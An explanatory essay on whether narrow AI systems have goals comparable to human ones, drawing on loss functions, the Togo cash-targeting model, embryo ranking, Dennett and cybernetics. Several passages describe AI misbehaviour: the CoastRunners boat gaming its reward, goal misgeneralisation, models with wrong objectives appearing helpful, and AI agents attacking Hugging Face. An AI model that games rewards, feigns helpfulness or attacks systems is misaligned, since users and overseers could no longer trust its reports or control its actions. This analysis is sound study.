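# Whether the goals of narrow AI systems can be compared with human goals

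## The question and the meanings of "goal"

People use the word "goal" for both machines and humans. They say that a chess engine's goal is to win and that a woman's goal is to start a family. The two sentences have the same grammar, and both help a listener predict behavior. The engine will probably not give its queen away for nothing, and the woman will probably not sign up for three years alone at a polar station. It is harder to settle whether the sentences report the same kind of fact.

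Two uses of a word are comparable when the word names the same property in both. "Weighs" does so in "the suitcase weighs twenty kilos" and "the child weighs twenty kilos". The same scale can measure both, and whatever follows from the suitcase's weight also follows from the child's. "Runs" fails this test in "the tap is running" and "the boy is running". For "goal", one can ask whether the same sort of evidence would show that a woman has the goal of having children and that a chess engine has a goal, and whether the same conclusions would follow. If the woman learns that she cannot bear children, she may adopt, grieve, or decide that a different life would suit her. It is unclear whether anything in a chess engine corresponds to these responses.

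In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls a 1976 critique by the computer scientist Drew McDermott. He complained that programmers who label a piece of their program "GOAL" or "UNDERSTAND" mislead people, first of all themselves. He called such labels "wishful mnemonics" and suggested renaming the piece "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that it did what the old name implied. Mitchell sees the same habit in a remark by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that the goal of AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, "is to beat the best human players". She grants that DeepMind's scientists know that AlphaGo has no goals in the way humans do, but argues that such shorthand misleads the public and can influence experts' thinking without their noticing. She supports this psychological claim with quotations rather than experiments.

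Other people make the opposite mistake and refuse to use the word at all. They object that software cannot have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes this objection as an old reflex. Its answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do, though this shows only how people talk. A stronger counterexample is the attack by hundreds of AI agents in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The goal of hacking the site came from another AI agent and not from any human. This still leaves open what it is for an agent to have a goal, and *Math for AI safety* treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still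 to do.

### Narrow systems, training and run time

A narrow system is an AI system whose inputs, outputs and training all belong to one kind of task. Chess is a common example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside ranking web search results and classifying animal species, and contrasts narrow AI with general-purpose AI, which can perform a variety of tasks. A system's domain is the set of situations it can take in and act on. A chess engine's domain is the positions on a board and the legal moves from them, so the engine cannot take in information about its opponent's health.

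A language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise text. People disagree about whether such models are narrow. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) classes every existing AI system as domain-specific, from Go computers to large language models, and points out that a chess program cannot generate images. That is true of chess programs, but the point applies less well to systems that handle text, images and audio and also write software. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that if "language" counts as a single domain, the idea of a single domain becomes empty. The same paper, however, measures narrowness by how much human work it takes to fit a system to new circumstances, so a system that needs a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one that needs ten. By that measure,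 most large models are narrow too.

The breadth of a system's domain seems the better measure of generality for a question about goals, because it limits the outcomes the system could be aiming at. A system that can take in sentences about medicine, money and its own replacement has many more possible goals than one that can take in only chess positions, however much help either needs from engineers. By this measure, a present-day language model is a general-purpose system.

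Developers train most modern systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. Training adjusts a system's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network, until the outputs score better on some measure. Run time, also called inference, is the period afterwards, when people use the finished system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding commentary on the EU's AI Act, make a similar division between a building phase and a use phase, and note that a feature present in one phase may not persist in the other. This distinction matters for goals because the score that shaped a system in training may appear nowhere in the system at run time.

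In supervised learning, people give the system examples with the right answers. A spam filter learns from emails that someone has labelled "spam" or "not spam" and then sorts new ones. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things out without being given the right answers, receives a numerical reward when they go well, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more reward. The Commission's example is a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. Reinforcement learning produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In a neural network, this rule is spread over a great many weights, so nobody can read it off as a sentence.

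Language models go through several of these processes. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text, using the token that actually came next as the correct answer. They then refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, often using human ratings as the reward. If they add software that gives the model memory, a web browser and other tools, the result is an AI agent that users can give a goal in ordinary language.

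Some chess programs learn nothing. The European Commission describes a kind that searches through possible moves and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote, and lists it among the classical techniques that may fall outside the legal definition of an AI system. Other chess programs owe their strength to reinforcement learning. People ordinarily say "its goal is to win" about both kinds without asking which one they are looking at, so they can hardly be describing how the program got its ability.

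### Five things "the system's goal" may refer to

The first meaning of "goal" is the *designer's purpose*, which is what the people who build or use a system want to achieve with it. The makers of a chess engine may want to sell copies, win a computer championship or help club players find their mistakes. If they want to help club players, an engine that wins every game in a way no club player can follow has failed.

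The *task objective* is the formal score a system is trained or programmed to do well on. It may be a loss (a measure of error, which training reduces), a reward or an evaluation function. For AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess through reinforcement learning, the score was plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. For a chess engine with a hand-written formula, it is the number the formula assigns to a position.

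The European Commission distinguishes these two senses in law, using the example of a virtual assistant inside a company. The assistant's objective is to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures. Its intended purpose is to help a particular department with its work, and whether it succeeds also depends on the state of the documents, the instructions for use and how the assistant fits into the workflow. The assistant can therefore meet its objective without helping the department. Bengio and colleagues use the term "goal misspecification" for a related failure, in which developers specify an objective that imperfectly represents what they intended.

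A *behavioural goal* is one that an observer ascribes to a system because supposing that the system pursues it predicts the system's behaviour well. Someone who has never seen a chess engine's code can predict that it will step out of a checkmate threat by supposing that it is trying to win. The Commission's guidelines also cover this sense, under the term "implicit objectives", which nobody has stated but which can be deduced from the system's behaviour. A system can have a behavioural goal without having a mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives the example of mathematics as a field, which never set itself the goal of discovering mathematical truths. An observer of its history and practices can still reasonably infer that the field as a whole has that goal and works towards it.

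It is also hard to decide exactly how to word a behavioural goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask how to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. Similarly, if a chess engine has won every game so far in under sixty moves, its record fits "to win" and "to win in under sixty moves" equally well.

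A *represented goal* is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and steers the system's choices towards it. For the chess engine, this would mean that something in the program or the network stands for checkmate, or for a won game, and steers the choice of move towards it. Game records alone cannot establish this. Researchers have to look inside the system, an approach that Rajcic and Søgaard call mechanistic and describe as the alternative to watching behaviour. There is a practical reason to use both approaches. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with the wrong internal objective may still look competent and helpful, because looking helpful serves that objective, so good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as systems grow more capable. The paper also calls the present evidence for deliberate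 scheming by AI systems limited and often anecdotal. Even without that evidence, the two senses of "goal" should be kept apart, since the same moves can come from different internal processes.

The last meaning is a *goal of one's own*, which belongs to the system itself and not only to the people who made or use it. For the engine to have such a goal, winning would have to be its own concern, not just its programmer's or user's. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether any machine can have a goal of this kind, and about what it would take. This is the ordinary sense of "goal" when we talk about the woman, and her goal is her own even if someone else gave her the idea.

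### Design objectives and an agent's goals

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo drew a coarser distinction, between design objectives, which are the things an agent has been selected or designed to do well at, and the goals that the agent itself wants to achieve. He gave the example of an insect, which contributes to a complex hierarchical society because evolution gave it the instincts to do so, and doesn't need to understand the society to play its part. Dennett calls this "competence without comprehension". Ngo said the same was true of the image classifiers of the time, and probably of AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, two programs that had learned to play video games at a high level. They could be good at meeting their design objectives without understanding what those objectives were or how their actions helped to meet them. He also imagined an agent that plays the stock market very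 well and accumulates power over society without understanding its effect on society or having the goal of gaining power.

The word "selected" extends the distinction to creatures that nobody designed, including people. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left descendants. Suppose the woman adopts two children and is content. She has achieved her goal of starting a family, but she has no biological descendants. Her goal therefore differs from the standard that shaped her ancestors, and we can easily tell which of the two is hers.

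For the chess engine, the corresponding question is whether anything falls on the second side of Ngo's line. The designer's purpose and the task objective both fall on the first side. A goal of one's own falls on the second, and a represented goal is at least a candidate for it. A behavioural goal fits on neither, because an observer can ascribe one to an insect or an engine while leaving open whether it wants anything. Engineers already rely on some version of the distinction. Bengio and colleagues define "goal misgeneralisation" as a training failure in which a system learns a goal that fits its training data but carries over wrongly to new data. This definition makes sense only if the goal a system has learned can differ from the one its developers were training it towards. Ngo's line does not by itself provide a way to identify a system's own goals, and he went on to propose six traits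 for judging how far a system has them.

This suggests that some of the five senses allow a comparison between machines and people, that others do not, and that confusion arises when a speaker switches from one sense to another. The claim needs testing, but it is somewhat plausible at first sight. The behavioural definition that Rajcic and Søgaard examine permits comparison, whatever its other faults, because it applies in principle to a human, an animal, a neural network or any other program. A task objective has no such ready counterpart in a human life, since no one wrote down a formula for the woman's success and adjusted her until she scored well on it.

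Confusing different meanings of "goal" can lead to two opposite errors. Anthropomorphism is the assumption, without evidence, that a system works or wants as a human does. For example, someone may start from the task objective, that a chess engine's goal is to win, and reason that the engine must hate being switched off in a winning position because anyone who wants to win would. That may be true of people, but it gives no reason to think the same of a program that receives only chess positions. Mechanomorphism is the assumption, also without evidence, that a system must behave like a stereotypical simple machine. For example, someone may observe that the engine has no goal of its own, infer that it merely does what its programmers told it to do, and conclude that it cannot find a plan they would have missed. That conclusion is wrong, since chess engines routinely beat their own programmers.

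## The task objectives of narrow systems

The programmers of a chess engine choose the score it plays for, even if the engine can beat them. That score is its task objective. It is the most tangible of the things people call a system's goal, because engineers write it down as a formula. Losses, rewards and evaluation functions are used at different times, which affects what one can conclude from them about a finished system.

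### Loss, reward and evaluation functions

When a system's output is a quantity, engineers often use the mean squared error as the loss. They subtract the true value from each prediction, square the difference and average the squares. Suppose three households consume $1.00, $1.50 and $3.00 worth of goods per person per day, and two models estimate these figures.

| Household | True value | Model A predicts | Squared error | Model B predicts | Squared error |
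|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.040 | 1.30 | 0.090 |
| Tailor | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.010 | 1.25 | 0.063 |
| Shopkeeper | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.250 | 2.95 | 0.003 |
| Mean | | | 0.100 | | 0.052 |

Model B is about twice as good as model A by this loss. But suppose an aid agency can afford to help only one household and picks the one with the lowest prediction. It would pick the farmer, who is the poorest, if it used model A, but the tailor if it used model B. Most of model A's loss comes from a fifty-cent error in its prediction for the shopkeeper, which doesn't affect which household it ranks as poorest.

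Gradient boosting is one way to reduce such a loss. Training starts with the same guess for everyone, here the average of 1.83 dollars, which is 0.83 too high for the farmer and 1.17 too low for the shopkeeper. The software builds a small decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, to predict these errors. It adds a fraction of the tree's answer to the guess, works out the new errors and builds another tree. When training ends, the software keeps the trees but no longer uses the loss, because computing it requires the right answer, which is unknown for the households that need a prediction.

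In reinforcement learning, the reward comes after each action, and training aims at a high total over a whole episode, such as a game. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of DQN, a program that learned Atari video games with the game score as its reward. The difficulty is that an action may earn nothing and still be necessary for earning something later. DQN dealt with this through Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of

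R + γQ(next state, best next action) − Q(state, action),

where R is the reward just received and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that a door leads to a treasure worth 10 points, that every estimate starts at zero, that γ is 0.9 and that each update goes half of the way. The first time the program takes the treasure, the estimate for taking it rises from 0 to 5. The next time it goes through the door, it receives no points, but the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The door has never paid a point, and the program now favours it.

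Engineers often freeze a policy once it performs well enough. From then on, the policy acts on what it has learned and needs no reward signal. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, contrasts such systems with people, who keep learning from feedback while they act.

A search-based chess engine, on the other hand, uses its score while it plays. Its evaluation function scores how good a position is for the engine's side. A crude one adds up the engine's pieces, counting one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen, and subtracts the opponent's total. To choose a move, the engine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those and so on to some depth, and scores the final positions. It then works backwards, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent is to move and the highest wherever the engine is.

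Suppose material is level and the engine's queen can take a knight. The capture puts the engine three points up if the opponent doesn't recapture, but six points down if the opponent takes the queen. The engine scores each move by the opponent's best reply, so the capture scores minus six. A quiet move that keeps material level against every reply scores zero, so the engine plays that instead. Real engines look much further ahead and skip branches that cannot affect the result, but they choose moves on the same principle.

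If a programmer changed the value of a queen to two points, the engine would start swapping queens for knights in its next game. Changing a loss function after training would have no effect until somebody trained the system again. Some engines use both kinds of score. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has a neural network that was trained to minimize a loss and whose output serves as the evaluation function during play. AlphaZero likewise learned from wins and losses to estimate the result from a given position, and its search uses those estimates at every move.

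### Predicting consumption in Togo

In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to the rural poor during the COVID-19 pandemic, but it had no register of them. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built to help. The government chose the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. It had enough money for about 29 per cent of the people there and wanted the money to go to the poorest.

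The model's inputs were up to 1,042 figures for each phone subscriber, calculated from the phone companies' records, such as how often the person called at night, which parts of the country the calls came from and how much mobile money changed hands. The output was an estimate of the person's daily consumption in dollars. To train the model, the researchers needed subscribers whose consumption they knew. They surveyed 8,915 people by phone, but measuring consumption properly means asking about more than 200 items, which was not feasible by phone. They instead used a proxy means test, a formula that estimates consumption from a dozen facts about a household's possessions and members. Across the country, this formula accounts for about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. The phone model was therefore trained to predict an estimate of consumption, and its predictions had a correlation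 of 0.41 with that estimate.

The researchers used LightGBM, Microsoft's gradient-boosting software, whose default loss for predicting a quantity is the squared error. This loss has no term for cash or for the poorest 29 per cent, so it counts an error about a comfortable household as heavily as an equal error about a destitute one.

When Aiken and colleagues simulated the programme on their survey sample, the phone model missed 53 per cent of the people it should have reached, while choosing at random would have missed about 70 per cent. The government's other options would have missed between 59 and 78 per cent, the worst being its earlier rule of paying informal workers. These figures rely on the proxy formula to define who was poor. They also leave out people the model never assessed. To be paid, a person needed a phone and a voter card and had to register, and only about 40 per cent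 of eligible people tried.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (2023), by the same research group, reports a later test of whether the money helped. It was a randomised trial among 49,083 people who had registered and qualified, some of whom received their payments months before the others. Surveys showed modest gains for those paid early, including 0.06 standard deviations in food security and 0.07 in mental health. When the researchers tried to detect these gains using phone records and machine learning instead of surveys, the results differed considerably. *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, suggests that the payments may have been too small to show up in the phone data, and that changes in welfare are harder to detect than levels of poverty. The government wanted people in lockdown to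 be able to eat, and a phone model that is useful for deciding whom to pay can still be a poor guide to whether the payments achieved that.

### Ranking embryos for transfer

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several usable embryos, and the clinic must choose which to transfer to the womb first. Embryologists traditionally judge them by their appearance under a microscope. iDAScore, a program from the IVF equipment maker Vitrolife, automatically scores each embryo from 1.0 to 9.9, using 128 images of its development taken an hour apart. The program receives no information about the patient, not even her age. *Towards Automation in IVF*, a test of the program at a clinic that was not involved in its training, describes it as decision support that leaves the final choice to the user.

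*Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers trained an AI system to select embryos. For 14,644 transferred embryos, they knew whether an ultrasound scan after seven weeks had found a heartbeat, and the scan had found one in 4,337 cases. Another 101,188 embryos had no outcome because clinics had discarded them, and the developers labelled these as failures.

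Training minimised a focal loss, a loss for yes-or-no questions that gives little weight to cases the model already gets right. With Vitrolife's settings, the loss is ½ × (1 − p)² × (−ln p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. For an embryo that did produce a heartbeat, the loss is about 0.0005 if the model predicts 0.9 and about 0.295 if it predicts 0.3, more than 500 times as much.

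Berntsen and colleagues measured the program's performance by the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The figure was 0.67 among transferred embryos and 0.95 among all embryos. Most of the failures in the second group were embryos that clinics had already rejected, so the higher figure probably reflects, in large part, agreement with embryologists. *Development and validation of deep learning based embryo selection* (Lassen, Kragh and colleagues, 2023) reports figures between 0.62 and 0.71 for a later version of the program on transferred embryos, depending on the day of transfer.

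The more important test is whether patients do as well when the program chooses. *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 1,066 women at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe. An embryologist first picked an embryo for each woman by standard grading. A random draw then determined whether the clinic transferred that embryo or the one with the highest iDAScore. The researchers hoped to show that the program was at most five percentage points worse.

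They could not show this. The pregnancy rate was 46.5 per cent with iDAScore and 48.2 per cent with standard grading. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from 7.7 points worse to 4.3 points better, so the trial did not establish that the program was worse either. The live birth rates were 39.8 and 43.5 per cent, a difference that could also be due to chance. In about two thirds of the iDAScore group, the program and the embryologist had picked the same embryo, which limited how much the results could differ. The program was clearly faster, taking 21 seconds on average to choose an embryo instead of 208. Vitrolife paid for the trial, and its employees helped to design it and write it up, though independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

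"Pregnancy" here means a heartbeat on an ultrasound scan. Illingworth and colleagues made this their main measure because the program had learned from heartbeats, but they acknowledge that birth is normally the definitive outcome in fertility research, and the patients wanted a child. *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026* (Dirican, 2026), a review, found no other published randomised trial of such a program. It also identifies a further limit on what ranking embryos can do for patients. If a clinic freezes the spare embryos and transfers them one at a time, it eventually transfers every viable one. A better order may bring a pregnancy sooner or spare a woman a failed transfer, but it cannot change the total number of births.

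iDAScore may look like a chess engine's evaluation function, since it produces a number and the highest number wins. But the program only scores the embryos, and it is the clinic that applies the rule of transferring the top one. The same is true in Togo, where the government set the cut-off for payment. A chess engine contains both the score and the procedure for choosing by it.

### The boat that did not finish the race

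In both of these systems, the task objective falls somewhat short of what the users want, but lowering the loss still broadly serves them. The result was worse in an early case from reinforcement learning. In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward because they expected a high score to go with good racing.

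The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the course. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define this kind of failure in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a stand-in reward "unhackable" if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. The CoastRunners score fails that test. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such rewards come about because reward functions often mix up what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to it. A human player who wants to win the race hits targets along the way, but the CoastRunners score rewarded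 hitting targets as an end in itself.

The phone model and the embryo model had less opportunity to go wrong in this way because they could improve during training only by getting closer to answers fixed in advance. The boat program could try different actions, so it could find a way of scoring that its designers had not thought of.

### Is reward what the trained system pursues?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues against assuming that a trained system wants reward, as people naturally do when they say that the boat program wanted points. A reward arrives after an action and changes the network's weights so that whatever led to the action becomes more likely next time. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the network need not contain anything that represents it, let alone choose actions in order to get it. The network's actions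 could end up being guided by anything that reliably went along with reward in training.

Turner's definition makes the disagreement testable in principle. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza. CoastRunners offers no such choice, because hitting a target always brings points. Testing the boat would require putting it in a version of the game where some targets give no points and points come from somewhere else. If it kept circling among the targets that give no points, "it wants points" would be the wrong description. The published behaviour does not show whether that description is right.

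An obvious objection is that some programs do optimise their reward. A program that plans ahead by calculating the expected reward of each course of action, and then takes the best one, is plainly aiming at reward. AlphaZero comes close to this, since its search looks for moves with a good expected result. Turner largely concedes the point in a note added in 2023, which limits the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods. These adjust a policy directly from rewards without using a model of how the environment will respond. The limit makes the claim more defensible but much narrower than the essay's title suggests.

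Even within those limits, another objection is that if training keeps strengthening whatever scores best, a network that aims at reward should eventually beat one that aims at something merely correlated with it. A defender of Turner can reply that training strengthens only what the network tries. If points and targets always coincide in training, a network that aims at points scores no higher. This reply seems right as far as it goes, but it means that whether a system aims at reward depends on what happened in its particular training, so the reward formula and the name of the algorithm are not enough to answer the question. Knowing what a system was rewarded for therefore allows a reasonable first guess about what it will do in familiar situations, but a much weaker one about what it would do if reward no longer coincided with the things that usually accompany it.

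### Do learned rewards make an agent?

Butlin thinks that reinforcement learning gives a system goals, in a minimal sense, and that supervised learning does not. He starts from the fact that an entity's history can set a standard for its activity. Natural selection favoured hearts that pump blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, and a heart can do it well or badly. But a heart isn't an agent, so having a goal must require more than having a function.

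The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed that a system acts when it has learned to produce a certain output in response to an internal state, partly because that state corresponds to something in its surroundings. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier, would meet it too. AlexNet learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern because that pattern corresponds to pictures of pandas, yet it does not seem to pursue anything.

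In Butlin's view, AlexNet lacks sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. In supervised learning, the system's output has no effect on which example comes next. In reinforcement learning, an action helps determine the next situation, and the learning process uses that fact, as it did when the worthless door gained value from the treasure behind it. Butlin concludes that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that is sensitive to instrumental value. He therefore attributes functions to both kinds of system, but goals only to those trained by reinforcement learning.

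By this standard, neither of the two systems above is an agent. In training, the score for one embryo did not affect which embryo the program was given next. The Togo model is a slightly harder case. Its predictions helped decide who received cash, and J-PAL reports that the cash slightly increased recipients' phone use, which is the kind of data the model takes in. But the model had learned from records made before the payments, so its training did not use this effect. On Butlin's account, a system that decided on payments month after month and learned from how recipients fared could have a goal, even if it used the same phone records.

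Chess is a harder case for Butlin's account. An engine with a hand-written evaluation function picks moves entirely for what they lead to, but Butlin holds that a planner working from a model its programmers supplied is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. AlphaZero learned by reinforcement, so he counts it as an agent. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he goes further and argues that reinforcement learning systems that search ahead with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. His view therefore implies that AlphaZero acts for reasons but the hand-written engine does not act at all, even though both search ahead.

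Butlin accepts an even starker version of this. If engineers used supervised learning to copy the policy of a reinforcement learning system, the copy could behave identically and still not be an agent. A theory could avoid this result by looking at how a system chooses its outputs instead of how it learned to choose them. Butlin replies that such a theory could not easily distinguish AlexNet from DQN, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. That is a fair objection to a theory based on reasoning alone, but it has less force for anyone who doubts that one of the two must be an agent and the other not, or who thinks that looking ahead is a better sign of having a goal than a history of learning.

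Butlin says his account of goals is not meant to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind when acting, and that it still needs testing against animals and other living things. On this account, AlphaZero can have a goal without having any idea that it is playing chess.

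## Goals read off from behaviour

In Butlin's account, a system's goals depend on how it learned. An older view defines goals by behaviour alone, regardless of the system's history or internal workings. If this is right, a machine and a person can have goals in exactly the same sense, and anyone can check whether they do by watching them.

### Torpedoes and thermostats

The best-known early statement of this view is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. They wanted to classify behaviour without regard to what the behaving thing is made of. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

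The essay calls behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to something else. A roulette wheel does not qualify, because it is designed to have no purpose. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but it does not qualify either, because its hands are not moving towards any final position. A target-seeking torpedo does qualify, because reaching the ship is part of how it works.

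The torpedo uses negative feedback, in which the gap between where a system is and where it should be drives a correction that narrows the gap. If the ship turns left, its signals steer the torpedo left. Some purposeful behaviour uses such signals only at the start. A frog, for example, looks at a fly before striking, but strikes too fast to correct its aim on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that the same analysis applied to people. A machine that corrects its course too strongly will swing further to each side each time and miss. Similarly, when a patient with a damaged cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

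A household thermostat also fits the definition, although the essay doesn't mention one. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on when the room cools to 19 degrees and off when it reaches 21. If someone opens a window, the heating runs longer.

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if other things moved around it. He also doubted that one could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo that misses its target will quite reliably end up on the seabed, but we don't call the seabed its goal, probably because we know the navy wanted it to hit the target. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor objected to almost everything in the essay, and complained that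 he had offered no account of purpose himself. Taylor then proposed that behaviour is purposive when an agent desires something and behaves as it does because it believes that this will bring the thing about.

Taylor's account better explains behaviour aimed at goals that are out of reach. A man may search his coat for keys he left at the office. No signals from the keys guide his hand, so feedback from the goal cannot make the search purposeful. The search makes sense only if he believes the keys might be in the coat.

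But requiring beliefs and desires may not exclude machines. In a 1979 essay on ascribing mental qualities to machines, the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed to a thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and one goal, that the room should be all right. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even one about whether the heater was on. McCarthy considered such talk legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand or predict the machine. He conceded that we hardly need it for a thermostat, since we can easily see how one works, but he chose that example because definitions are easier to get right in a simple case.

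### Dennett's argument

Dennett's intentional stance gives this approach its most developed defence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. There are three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can calculate it from physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as designed (the design stance), or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance).
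2. Someone who takes the intentional stance works out what the thing ought to believe in its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs.
3. For some things, this method works reliably across a wide range of behaviour, even where the other two would take far too long.
4. Having beliefs and goals consists in being a thing whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and widely.
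5. Therefore any person, animal or machine that the method predicts in this way really does have beliefs and goals.

Few people would dispute the first three premises. The method works for animals as well as chess engines. A bear hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce, and this description helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes.

The fourth premise is the controversial one. In its favour, we never inspect a neighbour's brain before saying that he wants a new car, and it is hard to name a fact about his wanting it that would make no difference to anything he might do or say. Against it, good evidence for something is usually distinct from the thing itself, as a high thermometer reading is distinct from the fever it indicates. Dennett answers that for belief and desire there is no further fact behind the evidence. Someone who thinks that wanting involves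 feeling something will not accept this, and it is difficult to see what observation could settle the matter.

Another worry is that the fourth premise gives goals to everything. If we say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it will stay there. Dennett replies that we can predict this just as well without giving the lectern a goal. This reply works for lecterns but makes the thermostat a borderline case, since "it switches on below 19 degrees" predicts its behaviour at least as well as "it wants the room at 20". The reply also seems to imply that a chess computer would lose its goals if someone could calculate every move from its circuits. Dennett denies this because he thinks that person would still miss a real pattern, for instance that a hundred chess computers with different circuits would all recapture if an opponent took their queen.

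### Putting a number on it

If having a goal means being predictable in a certain way, it should come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a formula for the degree, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse in the middle of a grid can go towards or away from a piece of cheese, which is either to its left or right.

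The observer begins by writing a candidate goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. Here it is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The next step is to say what a mouse with this goal would do. A perfect mouse would always go towards the cheese, but the method also has to allow for clumsy ones, so it considers every possible level of success. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse beyond the goal and how well the mouse does. For a single choice, this gives

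probability of an action = exp(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the actions.

The number β stands for how rational the mouse is. When β is zero, the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows, the mouse becomes more likely to pick the better option.

Finally, the observer measures how well these predictions match what the mouse does. The score is the average natural logarithm of the probability predicted for each choice the mouse made, minus the same average for a prediction that the mouse chooses at random. The observer uses the β that gives the highest score. Scores are in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms.

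Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best β is about 1.1, since exp(1.1) is about 3, exp(−1.1) is about ⅓, and 3 ÷ (3 + ⅓) = 0.9. The average logarithm is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or −0.325. For pure chance it is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The difference is about 0.37 nats.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average logarithm for the best prediction | Score in nats |
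|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.693 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.19 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row, which always runs away from the cheese, gets the top score because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident as always running towards it. MacDermott and colleagues suggest optionally putting a minus sign in front of the score when the behaviour does worse than chance.

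Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. The maximum score rises with both the number of options and the number of choices. A single choice between two options can score at most ln 2, or 0.69, while a chess move chosen from thirty legal ones can score up to ln 30, or 3.4. A chess engine would therefore easily outscore the mouse just by having more moves to choose from. To compare two systems fairly, one has to score them on the same decisions.

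MacDermott and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation in which an agent crossed a grid of forty squares to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. As they made more of the agent's moves random, its score for that goal fell towards zero, as expected.

### Ability and willingness

A mouse that ignores cheese half the time may not want it, or may be unable to smell it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises the same problem for AI agents, which may fail repeatedly because they lack the ability rather than the goal.

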